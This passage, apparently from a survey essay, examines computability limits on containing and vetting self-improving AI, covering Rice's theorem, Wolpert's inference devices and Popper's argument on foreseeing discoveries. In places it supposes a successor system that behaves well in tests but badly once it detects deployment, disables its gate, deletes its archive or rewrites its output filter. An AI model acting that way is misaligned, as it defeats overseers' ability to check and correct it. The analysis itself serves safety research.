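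Alfonseca's team also invokes Rice's theorem directly. They state that any non-trivial property of a Turing machine is undecidable, and give "harm humans" and "display superintelligence" as examples. Fox objects that this omits the condition that the property must be behavioural. He calls behavioural traits semantic and all others syntactic, and argues that many of the traits people care about are probably syntactic. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent even if its answers were the same, so intelligence seems to depend partly on speed. He argues similarly that a machine that takes too long over every moral decision isn't a moral machine, since delay can itself do harm.

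Fox thinks containment is probably syntactic too. He imagines a machine that writes a secret in its memory, erases it, and gives the same output as a harmless machine. Anyone watching its memory could read the secret. If containment means that nothing leaks during the computation or in the output, two machines with identical outputs can differ in whether they are contained, so Rice's theorem does not apply.

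Fox presents this as a suspicion, and he grants that containment is undecidable if we define it by outputs alone, as Alfonseca and colleagues do. Syntactic traits can also be undecidable, such as being the shortest program for a task. Fox proves that any non-trivial trait that is semantic apart from finitely many exceptions is still undecidable. The main proof by Alfonseca's team uses the halting problem, not Rice's theorem. HaltHarm would also defeat a checker for Fox's stricter definition if we replaced the harmful instruction with one that reveals a secret and made sure that T reveals nothing as it runs.

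His objection is stronger against their claim that we could not decide whether a machine is intelligent, because that claim relies on Rice's theorem alone. It also affects the general form of Theorem 1, which covers only behavioural scores. A score that rewards speed is not behavioural, and a B that has to run the whole gate before it answers will be slow.

### Will a safe system stay safe?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, asks whether a checker could know in advance that a safe system will still be safe after modifying itself. He represents self-modification as a total program Φ, which takes the text of a system and returns the text of its successor. He counts a system as safe if its behaviour belongs to some chosen set of safe behaviours. His theorem states that, under certain assumptions, no program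 can decide for every system whether Φ preserves its status, so that a safe system stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. The assumptions are these:

- If two systems behave alike, Φ gives them successors that behave alike.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.
- At least one safe system has an unsafe successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ preserves its status". This property is behavioural, by the assumption about systems that behave alike. It is also non-trivial, because the program that never outputs anything has it and the safe system with the unsafe successor lacks it. The property is therefore undecidable.

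Requiring Φ to treat systems with the same behaviour alike is a strong restriction. Two programs that differ only in their comments behave identically, but a language model that rewrites them may well respond to the comments and produce different successors. The proof doesn't cover this kind of self-modification.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the theorem that, even if we know a system is safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next modification, so we can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. This doesn't follow, as one of his own examples shows. In the example, a system is safe if it halts on every input, and Φ produces a successor that runs forever on every input except possibly 0. No successor is safe, so a checker that always predicts "unsafe" is always right. The theorem still holds for this example, but only because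 the checker in the theorem must also decide whether the present system is safe.

The larger conclusion also holds for some other kinds of self-modification. Suppose a system is safe if it outputs 1 on input 0, and its successor's output on each input n is the old system's output on n + 1. The successor is then safe exactly when the old system outputs 1 on input 1. Knowing what the old system does on input 0 doesn't settle this, and no program can decide it for every system. By contrast, suppose safety means never outputting the word X, and every successor keeps a last line that deletes each X from its output. Such a system can keep changing its behaviour forever, and we can still be certain it will remain safe. The theorem doesn't apply here because no safe system has an unsafe successor. Whether anyone can certify lasting safety depends on how the system modifies itself.

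He also considers having one AI supervise another. He thinks any supervisor able to check a fully general system must itself be fully general, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on without end. But a gate that requires proofs can be a short program, and it can check proofs about systems far more capable than itself without ever accepting an invalid one. It will reject some good successors, which is reasonable for a supervisor whose main task is to prevent harm.

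### Does lasting improvement need a perfect gate?

The theorems show that no gate is both sound and complete. The sceptical argument also assumes that lasting improvement requires such a gate, and this assumption is its weakest step. Moser and colleagues themselves write that their theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur."

An incomplete gate can allow improvement to continue forever. Suppose a program's score is how many whole numbers, counting up from 1, it squares correctly before it first fails. Let A be a table of the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. The gate accepts B only if A and B are both plain tables, B is longer, and every entry in B is correct. The gate can check this by reading both programs and multiplying, so it always finishes, and everything it accepts is an improvement. The table can grow to eleven entries, then twelve, and so on forever.

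The gate in this example is very far from complete. It rejects the one-line program that multiplies its input by itself, which is better than any table. The sceptic can fairly reply that a sound gate might admit an endless series of small improvements and reject the ones that matter. Whether this happens in practice depends on how many valuable changes come in a form the gate can recognise, which cannot be determined from undecidability theorems.

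A gate needs to establish only the properties that matter, and only for the successors that A actually proposes. Vetting therefore doesn't require predicting everything that any program might do. If A writes B together with an argument for B's correctness, as engineers do for some verified software, checking B is much easier than checking an arbitrary program.

A gate doesn't have to be sound either. Engineers improve current systems, including self-modifying ones, by testing them rather than by proving that each change is beneficial. Tests sometimes let a harmful change through, but a single bad change need not end the improvement. If nine accepted changes in ten raise a score by one point and the tenth lowers it by one, the score still rises by 0.8 points per change on average. The Darwin Gödel Machine could also return to an earlier agent in its archive if a later version turned out badly.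 Tests can mislead more systematically, though. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls.

The sceptic has a stronger case when a mistake cannot be undone, for example if a successor disables the gate or deletes the archive. If each round carried an independent 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the chance per round were one in a million, the chance of completing all 100 would be about 99.99%. The theorems don't determine which figure is closer to the truth for a given system, because that depends on the successors it proposes and the tests it applies to them.

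## Does the limit hold for any predictor that is part of the world it predicts?

Ord and Kieu argued that a machine more powerful than any ordinary program could, in theory, avoid the limit set by the halting theorem. Wolpert (2007) proves in *Physical limits of inference* that even such a machine would face some limit because it exists inside the world it predicts. The only fact about the predictor that the proof needs is that its answers are events in that world.

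### Histories, setups and conclusions

Let U be the set of all the histories a world could have. Each history u covers all of space and time and obeys the world's laws. Any quantity we might ask about, such as whether the sky over Greenwich is cloudy at noon tomorrow, has a value in each history, so it is a function on U. Wolpert represents a predictor, which he calls an inference device, by two more functions on U:

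- The setup function X gives the state in which someone has prepared the device, including its program, its data and the question it has to answer.
- The conclusion function Y gives the device's answer, which is 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

Suppose a quantity Γ can take at least two values. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x such that in every history u with X(u) = x,

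Y(u) = 1, if Γ(u) = γ;

Y(u) = −1, if Γ(u) ≠ γ.

So for each question of the form "Is Γ equal to γ?", some way of setting up the device guarantees a correct answer. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, restates the theory more simply and gives an example with only three possible histories:

| History | X | Y | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
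| b | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 | 2 |

With setup 1, the history is either a or c. The device answers "yes" in a, where Γ is 1, and "no" in c, where Γ is 2, so it answers "Is Γ equal to 1?" correctly in both. Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where the device answers "no" and Γ is 1, so it answers "Is Γ equal to 2?" correctly. The device therefore infers Γ.

The device in Setup 2 can only ever answer "no", which may look like cheating, but Wolpert allows it. His definition counts answers that are right by accident and doesn't require the device to understand the question. It also doesn't require the device to answer before the event, so it covers observing and remembering as well as predicting. This leniency makes the impossibility results stronger, because a device that fails this test also fails any test that adds requirements.

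### The question that defeats each device

Now let Γ be the device's own conclusion, Y. To infer Y, the device must be able to answer both "Will your answer be yes?" and "Will your answer be no?" The first is easy, because either answer is correct. The second is impossible, because the correct answer is always the opposite of the one the device gives. A correct answer would require Y(u) = −Y(u), but Y(u) is either 1 or −1. So no device infers its own conclusion, which means that for every device there is at least one quantity it doesn't infer.

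The device can fail even on a question that doesn't mention it. Suppose it is a computer that gives its answer at eleven o'clock, in a deterministic world where different states never merge into one. Let H be the set of noon states that follow from the eleven o'clock states in which the answer is "yes". Then "Will the world be outside H at noon?" has the same answer as "Will your answer be no?" Wolpert notes that the device has no guarantee of being right even if its program explicitly contains the correct answer.

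Wolpert presents this as a correction to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee the whole future. No such intellect could exist inside the universe, even if the universe were deterministic. The proof does not rely on chaos, quantum uncertainty, the speed of light or any limit on computing power. It also works in a world with finitely many histories, so it applies even to a computer with a fixed memory, for which the halting problem can be solved in principle.

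The theorem that no device infers itself applies when a device must predict its own answer and the correct answer is defined as the opposite of the one it gives. A chess program can still announce its move and then play it, because the announcement and the move are separate events.

### Two devices that predict each other

A question that one device cannot answer correctly might be easy for another, so Wolpert asks what two devices can infer about each other. He calls them distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. One device infers another if it infers the other's conclusion. He proves that no two distinguishable devices can infer each other.

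To prove it, suppose that two distinguishable devices, Alice and Bob, infer each other. Then Alice has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Bob answer yes?" In every history with that setup, her answer is the same as his. Bob has a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will Alice answer no?", and in every history with that setup, his answer is the opposite of hers. Since the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history their answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

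Wolpert illustrates the theorem with a grid. Each place on the grid holds a purple particle and a yellow one, and each particle's spin points up or down. A history consists of one place and the two spins there. The purple device's setup is the row, and its conclusion is the purple spin, with "up" meaning "yes". The yellow device's setup is the column, and its conclusion is the yellow spin. Two rows and two columns are enough:

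| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | purple up, yellow up | purple down, yellow down |
| Row 2 | purple up, yellow down | purple down, yellow up |

In row 1 the spins always match, so a purple device set to row 1 correctly answers "Is yellow up?" whatever the column. In row 2 they always differ, so the same device set to row 2 correctly answers "Is yellow down?" The purple device therefore infers the yellow one. For the yellow device to infer the purple one, it would need one column in which the spins always match and another in which they always differ. But every column crosses both rows, so it contains one matching pair and one differing pair. A larger grid would not help, because every column would still cross the two rows that the purple device relies on.

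It follows that in any set of devices that are all distinguishable from one another, at most one can infer all the others. Wolpert had already concluded in *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems, Part II* that nobody can build a computer certain to predict the behaviour of every system outside itself before that behaviour occurs.

The limit can fail without distinguishability. Suppose a single switch sets both Alice and Bob. In position 1 their answers always match, and in position 2 they always differ. Each then infers the other, because the combination that caused the contradiction, with Alice set to match and Bob set to differ, never occurs.

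Wolpert also defines a stronger relation, in which one device can impose any setup on another and still answer both "Will the other device answer yes?" and "Will the other device answer no?" This is his counterpart of one computer emulating another on any chosen input. No two devices can do this to each other, even if they share a switch. A device with finitely many setups also cannot do it to an exact copy of itself. It would need two setups for each of the copy's, one per question, but it has only as many setups as the copy. A finite device can still infer a copy of itself in the weaker sense, without imposing the copy's setup.

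### How often must two devices be wrong?

These theorems concern guaranteed correctness. To allow for some errors, Wolpert gives each history a probability. For each question, he scores a right answer 1 and a wrong one −1, averages the score over the histories with a given setup, and takes the setup with the highest average. The device's accuracy ε is the average of these highest scores over all the questions. Its average error rate is (1 − ε)/2, so a device that is always right has accuracy 1 and one that guesses has accuracy 0.

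Suppose each of two devices has two setups, equally likely and statistically independent of the other device's. Let ε₁ be the accuracy with which the first infers the second, and ε₂ the accuracy with which the second infers the first. Wolpert proves that

ε₁ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

Both devices can reach an accuracy of 1/2. Each then answers one of its two questions perfectly and does no better than chance on the other, for an average error rate of 25%. Wolpert compares the bound to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which also limits a product, but the resemblance is purely formal. In 2017 he introduces the bound as a result about the product of two error probabilities, but he multiplies the accuracies.

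The formulas in his proof imply a limit on the two devices' error rates. Let a be the probability that the devices agree when both are in their first setup, minus the probability that they agree when both are in their second. Let b be the same difference between the two mixed combinations. Then ε₁ = |a + b|/2 and ε₂ = |a − b|/2. Their sum is the larger of |a| and |b|, which cannot exceed 1, so the error rates must add up to at least 50%. In the grid above, if all four places are equally likely, the purple device is never wrong and the yellow one is wrong half the time.

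The bound is much looser if some setups are rare. Wolpert describes two distinguishable devices that can both come arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. In one version, both devices are in their first setup in 94% of histories, and each of the other three combinations occurs in 2%. Each device then answers one question correctly about 98% of the time and the other every time. He suggests that statistical independence restores the strong restriction, but under his general formula this also depends on how often each setup occurs. If each device is in its second setup only 4% of the time, independently of the other, the formula still allows ε₁ε₂ to reach about 0.92. Two systems can therefore predict each other well if they rarely enter the combination that produces the contradiction.

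### Is the result trivial?

Wolpert calls the proofs of his theorems about Laplace's intellect "almost trivial" and says that the interest lies in their implications. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All* that the limit on predicting a universe that contains you "always seemed pretty obvious to me", and he doubts that Laplace would have disagreed. He grants that it is often useful to spell out the assumptions behind an idea.

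A more serious objection is that the quantity a device fails to infer is constructed specifically for that device. Wolpert proves that for any given quantity, some device infers it, and he acknowledges that the limits often don't matter in practice, because we usually want a device to infer particular quantities, not every possible one. The theorem about two devices is less contrived, since the quantity that one device fails to infer is the other's answer. But it guarantees a failure only if the other device can infer the first perfectly, and most things we want to predict, such as the weather, make no predictions about us.

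In the same article, the physicist Philippe Binder suggests that researchers seeking unified laws can hope for at most a "theory of almost everything". This doesn't follow from the limit if the theory consists only of laws. Wolpert's three-history world can be completely described in a small table, yet the device in it cannot answer every question about itself.

### Forecasts that reach the system

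Philosophers have discussed a similar puzzle, now called the paradox of predictability, since at least 1960. In a deterministic world, a person's choices follow from earlier facts, so a good enough forecaster should be able to announce them. But a stubborn person who hears the forecast can do the opposite. So can a simple machine, such as a lamp with a card reader that switches off when given a card marked "on" and on when given one marked "off". Nobody can insert a card with a correct forecast, but a bystander who sees the card can forecast the lamp perfectly. The difficulty arises because the forecast reaches the lamp, not because the lamp's behaviour is complex.

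In 1960 Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, argued that even a complete description of a person's brain would not yield a forecast that the person was bound to believe, because believing it would change the brain. He claimed that a forecast cannot account for the effect of the person's learning it. Wolpert objects that control engineers routinely calculate such effects. Whether a self-consistent forecast exists depends on how the person reacts, and none exists for the lamp.

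Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that a person can sometimes defy a forecast even when it is hidden from them. Someone determined to be unpredictable, with the same information and computing ability as the forecaster, could work out the forecast and do the opposite. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed too much about time, because either the forecaster or the person may have enough time to simulate the other, but not both at once.

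Wolpert's second theorem, which doesn't involve time, leads to a similar conclusion. If the person and the forecaster are distinguishable, they can't both infer each other, but the theorem doesn't determine which of them fails. A stubborn person may still be predictable, because the forecaster may be the more capable of the two.

Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued in 2010 that determinism implies predictability only for an observer outside the universe, not for a predictor embedded in it. In 2019 Jenann Ismael used devices that act against any forecast they receive to argue that an intelligence like Laplace's could not exist within the world. Both arguments agree with Wolpert's first theorem. But an embedded forecaster can be right about the lamp if its forecast does not appear on the card, so being part of the world does not by itself make every forecast fail.

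### Building the contradiction into hardware

*Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (Wani, Perales-Eceiza and colleagues, August 2026) describes how to turn this contradiction into a laboratory procedure. For any predictor that reads a description of an experiment and forecasts one recorded bit by a fixed deadline, the paper uses Kleene's recursion theorem to construct an experiment that has access to its own description. The experiment's controller runs the predictor on that description, receives the forecast b, and sets the recorded bit to 1 − b.

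They propose doing this with a single photon in an interferometer, a device that splits the photon's path in two and recombines it. A control setting on one path determines which of two detectors the photon will reach. The controller waits for the forecast, then applies the setting that sends the photon to the other detector. The path is long enough to delay the photon until the controller has finished. The contradiction doesn't depend on quantum mechanics, as Wani's team acknowledges, and an ordinary computer could produce it. Making the predictor random doesn't avoid the contradiction, because the controller reads the forecast that the predictor actually produced.

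Wani's team stresses that this is a worst case and that a predictor might still be right about almost every ordinary experiment. The more useful part of the paper is a design rule they call "Gödel-safe". During a run, no information may pass from the description of the current experiment to any control that could affect the predicted result. The system can still respond to its sensors, log its self-analysis, or use that analysis to adjust later runs. According to Wani's team, current quantum error-correction systems already meet this condition because they respond to measurements without reading their own programs. The rule removes the contradiction but makes the system somewhat less flexible. It also doesn't make a predictor accurate, since a forecast can go wrong for many other reasons.

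### What remains for A and B

Suppose system A forecasts how its successor B will respond to some request. If B doesn't receive the forecast and can't reproduce it, Wolpert's theorems do not prevent A from being right. If B reads the forecast and does the opposite, that forecast will be wrong. A may still know what B will do. It can tell B "yes" and correctly record "no" in a log that B can't see.

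A forecast may be harder to conceal from a successor than from a stranger. B may contain a working copy of A, and if A is deterministic, B can run that copy on the same information to obtain the forecast. To prevent this, A could use data or random numbers that B lacks, or B's designers could make B act before it can finish the calculation. A may also write B's code, an advantage that Alice does not have over Bob. If A can rule out the setups in which B reverses A's answers, the two are no longer distinguishable and the theorem about mutual inference does not apply.

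A gate's verdict is harder to hide than other forecasts, because a successor in use can conclude that the gate accepted it. This alone does not create a paradox. Suppose a successor B behaves well in tests but badly whenever it detects that it is in use. The gate can treat "in use" as one more input and evaluate B's behaviour on it. B behaves badly on that input whatever the gate's verdict, so the gate can consistently reject B. The successor constructed by Moser and colleagues is different, because it reruns the gate and its behaviour depends on the result. A realistic gate may still fail to work out what B would do in use, but the cause would be the difficulty of analysing B, not a logical contradiction.

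### Can an agent compute how far ahead it can predict?

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a claim about a different kind of self-knowledge. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a predictor starts with an error of about ε, Ganguly assumes that after t steps its error is at least Cεe^(λt), where C is a constant and λ > 0 measures how fast errors grow. The error therefore exceeds any tolerance δ after about

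T = (1/λ) log(δ/(Cε))

steps, so there is a horizon beyond which the predictor is unreliable. This much is standard. Ganguly then claims that an agent cannot compute its own horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. The argument is that the agent would have to check its accuracy at every future time, from every starting state, and that this amounts to solving the halting problem.

The proof sketch doesn't establish this. Ganguly states only that the problem is related to the halting problem, and gives no reduction from it like the one that proves Rice's theorem. The agent also doesn't have to check every future time, because the formula for T gives a time by which the predictor must have failed. Checking all the starting states could still be difficult, but showing that would need a separate argument.

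The sketch also uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But a number can be computable even if nobody can prove its value. The horizon for one agent in one environment is a single number, so it is trivially computable.

Chaos alone doesn't make the horizon uncomputable. Suppose the angle of a clock hand doubles at every step, and a predictor doubles perfectly but may start with an error of up to 0.1 degrees. The error is at most 6.4 degrees after six steps and can reach 12.8 after seven. If the tolerance is 10 degrees, the horizon is six steps, and the predictor could calculate this itself. The example doesn't refute Ganguly's claim, which concerns a single method for all environments, and some version of that claim may well be true. A proof would have to construct environments in which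 finding the horizon reveals whether an arbitrary program halts.

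## Can a system foresee what it will come to know?

A predictor can calculate where a clock hand will point from the hand's starting position and the rule for its motion. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that discoveries are different, since anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it. He used this argument against what he called historicism, the view that history follows laws or patterns that let us predict its course. He also applied it to calculating machines, so it is relevant to whether a system can foresee what it or its successor will learn.

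### Popper's argument

Popper summarised the argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. It has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history that yields predictions as theoretical physics does.
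5. Historicism, which aims at such a theory, therefore fails.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that a growing population would run out of food. Malthus could not know what people would later learn about farming and population control, and the mass starvation he expected did not come. Karl Marx's forecast of socialist revolution had a further problem, because publishing it showed capitalists the weaknesses in their system, which they could then try to correct. His theory took no account of this new knowledge.

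The argument depends on the second step. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post by naimisha_forest, quotes Popper's reason for accepting it, which is that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." The post's example is that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

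Popper's argument still allows some social prediction. Economists, for example, can predict that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. The argument applies to historical developments only as far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. Popper admitted that his remark about today and tomorrow was not a logical proof, but said that he had given one elsewhere. It showed that no scientific predictor, human or machine, "can possibly predict, by scientific methods, its own future results". Any attempt succeeds only after the event, too late to count as a prediction. Popper added that the proof also covers groups of predictors that exchange information, so no society can predict its own future knowledge.

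### A calculator that forecasts itself

Popper developed the proof in a two-part 1950 article, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, and in *The Open Universe*, largely written by 1962 but not published until 1982. He was arguing against "scientific" determinism, the doctrine that science could in principle calculate every event in advance. To test it, he replaced Laplace's all-knowing intellect with a physical machine. According to Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, this machine has all the laws of physics and can perform any relevant calculation, but it is part of the system whose future it predicts.

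Takács attributes two obstacles to Popper, one physical and one logical. The physical obstacle begins with the machine's need for a description of its own present state. Recording that description changes the state, so the record is always slightly out of date. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's novel *Tristram Shandy* falls behind in a similar way, taking a year to write about the first day of his life. Popper also asked how accurately we must know the present to predict the future to a given accuracy, as the biologist John Maynard Smith explains in his London Review of Books review of *The Open Universe*. The question may have no usable answer, because a tiny difference now can produce a very large one later.

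Neither difficulty matters much for an ordinary computer. Its memory holds exact digits, and an operator can pause it, copy the memory and give the copy to another machine. The logical obstacle is harder to avoid. Popper based it on Gödel's first incompleteteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic and has axioms a program can list also has some statement it can neither prove nor refute. A calculator that answers questions by proof therefore leaves some questions unanswered, including some about its own answers. The diagonal program shows a similar limit more directly. According to Takács, Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that the halting theorem follows from the impossibility of self-prediction.

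Time provides a simpler argument. A prediction counts only if the predictor states it before the event, and the predictor needs time to calculate the answer and more time to state it. Suppose a machine will first obtain some result r at time t, and we ask it to predict r. It must finish calculating r at some time t₁ and state it at t₂, where

t₁ < t₂ < t.

But if the machine calculates r at t₁, it has already obtained r by then, so t was not the first time it did so. It therefore cannot state r before obtaining it.

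Running a copy of itself does not help the machine. A copy that runs at the same speed and starts the same task at the same moment reaches r only at time t, and the machine must then write the answer down. A faster copy would reach r earlier, but then the machine would again have r before t. Wolpert's theorem that no device infers its own conclusion is similar, but his proof doesn't involve time.

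This argument applies even when the machine is fast and the result is easy to compute. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 one at a time performs about a million additions. If it also contains the formula n(n + 1)/2, it can calculate the total, 500,000,500,000, in three operations and so predict the result of the long sum before that sum ends. But it cannot print the total before obtaining it by one of these methods.

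Popper drew a larger conclusion, that even a world governed by classical physics would be open. Readers disagree about how much he was claiming. Takács takes the impossibility of self-prediction to imply that the whole universe is indeterministic. Maynard Smith reports that Popper thought determinism as a philosophical doctrine could not be refuted, and wanted to show only that science does not support it. Only the weaker conclusion follows, because the adding program is subject to the same limit on announcing its results even though each of its steps determines the next.

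### The wheel

Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave a version of Popper's argument that doesn't involve machines. In his book *After Virtue* (1981), one person in the Old Stone Age predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first explains, struggling to find words for a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

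MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what a wheel is amounts to inventing it. He concluded that predicting radically new concepts makes no sense. His argument adds to Popper's, in which the forecaster lacks an answer, because MacIntyre's forecaster lacks the concepts needed to ask the question. Someone waiting for a coin toss can list both outcomes beforehand, but someone without the idea of a wheel cannot list it as a possible invention and wonder how likely it is.

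MacIntyre did not think this made inventions mysterious. Once the wheel exists, a historian can explain how people came to invent it, even though nobody could have written that explanation beforehand.

His story assumes that a prediction must describe the invention in full. But the first speaker could have said, "Within ten years someone will find a way for one person to move a load that now takes four." That prediction is definite, and a wheel would fulfil it. A sledge on ice would too, so making the prediction does not amount to inventing the wheel.

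### What the argument leaves open

Peter Urbach criticised Popper's reasoning in his 1978 paper *Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?* One difficulty is the word "only" in Popper's key sentence. An astronomer can work out tonight where Mars will appear tomorrow, and so can predict what tomorrow's observers will record. A defender of Popper may reply that the astronomer already knows the position, so it isn't something we shall know only tomorrow. But then the sentence is true by definition, because it excludes whatever we can anticipate, and Popper has given no reason to think that much of tomorrow's knowledge remains after that exclusion.

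On this reading, the argument may show only that nobody can describe a discovery in full and also correctly predict that it will first be made in the future. If a chemist writes down the structure of a new drug today and proves that it works, she cannot truthfully say that someone will first discover this next year, though she can say that other chemists will learn it next year, when she publishes. The argument leaves open whether she could find the drug today.

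Stating a result is also different from knowing that it is true. In 1900 anyone could have stated Fermat's last theorem, and many people believed it, but nobody had a proof. Popper's argument concerns knowledge obtained by scientific methods, so a lucky guess is not a counterexample. But such a guess shows that a forecaster may have the content of a future discovery and lack only the evidence.

We can sometimes be certain that someone will solve a problem before we know the solution. If n is a prime other than 2, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^90 by 91 leaves 64, so 91 is not prime. This proves that 91 has a smaller factor greater than 1, but it doesn't reveal the factor. We can now predict that a program testing 2, 3, 4 and so on will find one. A number that isn't prime always has such a factor no larger than its square root, which for 91 is about 9.5, so the program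 will succeed within eight divisions. It finds 7 on the sixth. For a number with hundreds of digits, the same kind of test is still quick, but no known method for ordinary computers finds the factors of every such number in a reasonable time.

There is also a gap between Popper's second step and his third. Even if future events depend on a discovery we can't foresee, we may still foresee the events if every possible discovery would affect them in the same way. If engineers are choosing between three designs for a bridge, and all three would carry lorries, we can predict that lorries will cross without knowing which design they will choose. Popper's concession about economic predictions allows for cases like this. How common they are in history is an empirical question, and Malthus's mistake shows that an unexpected discovery can also upset a forecast that isn't about discoveries.

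### A second predictor

Popper's proof concerns a predictor's own future results, which another predictor may be able to foresee. Horgan's *The Popper Paradox* reports Popper's complaint that, according to determinism, enough physics and chemistry would let us "predict what Mozart will write tomorrow". If someone simulated Mozart's brain quickly enough, they would have tomorrow's score today. This may be impossible in practice, but the argument about time doesn't exclude it, because the simulator would get the score a day before Mozart and neither would predict their own result before having it.

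Popper's extension of his argument to groups only partly answers this case. Mozart and the simulator form a group, which has the score as soon as the simulator does, so the group has not foreseen its own knowledge. But this doesn't show that nobody else can predict Mozart's discoveries. *The Poverty of Historicism* is about the knowledge of humanity as a whole, which has no outside forecaster. An AI system usually does, since its developers, its predecessor and rival systems can all make predictions about it. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) accordingly qualifies Popper's thesis, stating that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge both completely and from within the world.

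In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre held that I can't predict a decision I haven't yet made, but he granted that a second predictor might. If that predictor's own future decisions will affect mine, however, it has the same difficulty, because it hasn't made those decisions yet either. This limits forecasters who keep interacting with the person they predict. Takács goes further and argues that a predictor whose prediction affects an agent is no longer independent of it, so the problem becomes self-prediction. That claim is too strong, because a forecaster can often calculate the effect of its own forecast, as Wolpert replied to MacKay.

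### What A can forecast about B

Suppose that system A plans a successor B that will test 5,000 settings of a piece of software and keep the fastest. Each test takes one minute, and repeating a test always gives the same timing. Before B starts, A can foresee that B will finish in 5,000 minutes, about three and a half days, and will then know which setting is fastest. A can also foresee that B's choice will be at least as fast as the present setting, if that setting is on the list. A can predict when B will discover "the fastest setting on this list" without being able to say which setting that is.

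Popper's argument doesn't prevent A from finding out. A could run the tests itself, or notice a pattern in the settings that makes most of them unnecessary. The answer would then be A's discovery, and B's tests would only confirm it. Likewise, if A can state in full an improvement that B might find, and show that it works, A can adopt it without waiting for B. So by Popper's argument, A can't foresee, in full and with good evidence, an idea that neither A nor anyone else will have until B finds it. A designer who builds a successor to learn something new therefore can't foresee that discovery in this way.

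Now let B work without a list, free to invent new kinds of tests and tools. MacIntyre's point becomes relevant, because A may lack the concepts that B will use. A can still make forecasts that don't depend on those concepts:

- How many: if 20 of the last 100 proposed changes were improvements, A may expect about 20 in the next 100.
- How soon: if successive improvements have arrived about five days apart, A may expect the next within a week or so.
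- In what area: if B has access only to a compiler and its test results, its discoveries will probably concern compilers.

None of these forecasts is guaranteed. They assume that the future will resemble the past, and one of B's new ideas might make it different. If B finds a way to run its tests twice as fast, the number of improvements may rise, and if it runs out of easy changes, the number may fall. Malthus also forecast quantities, and he was wrong. Such forecasts are compatible with Popper's argument, but that doesn't make them reliable.

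A can sometimes do better by forecasting how B will respond to each thing B might learn. Suppose B reads a rain gauge every morning and closes a window if the reading is above 5 millimetres. A doesn't know tomorrow's rainfall, but it can prove that B will close the window whenever the reading exceeds that threshold. For a vetting procedure, this matters more than foreseeing the reading. Popper accepted that economists could make predictions of this kind, which state what will happen under given conditions.

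The method needs a description that covers everything B could learn. For a rain gauge, a single number is enough. If B reads text and writes programs, A cannot list in advance every idea B may pick up, but it can still prove things that hold whatever those ideas are. For example, A can prove what a fixed filter on B's messages will block, as with the last line that deletes every X. The proof fails if B could learn a way to rewrite the filter, so A would also have to prove that nothing B learns would let it do so.

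## What do these theorems say about a program that someone designed?

A can prove what a fixed filter will do to B's messages because the filter's author kept it simple enough to analyse. The halting theorem and Rice's theorem allow this because they concern predictors that must work for every program, and a designer can choose which programs to write.

### "Every" and "some"

As the diagonal proof showed, every predictor fails on some program, but no single program makes every predictor fail. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, extends this to testers that answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know" and whose "yes" and "no" answers are always correct. Every such tester answers "I don't know" for infinitely many programs, but for any one of those programs, a second tester can have the correct answer built in and otherwise give the same answers as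 the first.

Designers rely on a weaker claim, that some predictor is right about every program in some useful class. The theorem allows this, and the predictor's failures don't affect a designer who uses only programs in that class. The designer may not even need a class, since proving how one program behaves is enough to predict it.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge based its reply to Alfonseca's team on this point. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the theorem about harm with a limit in mathematics. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras's theorem can still be proved. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable, and engineers reason successfully about far more complicated programs.

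Alfonseca and colleagues tried to block this reply by assuming that a superintelligence can run anything a universal Turing machine can run, so that guaranteeing its safety would require guaranteeing the safety of arbitrary programs. CSER answers that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but nobody calls people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

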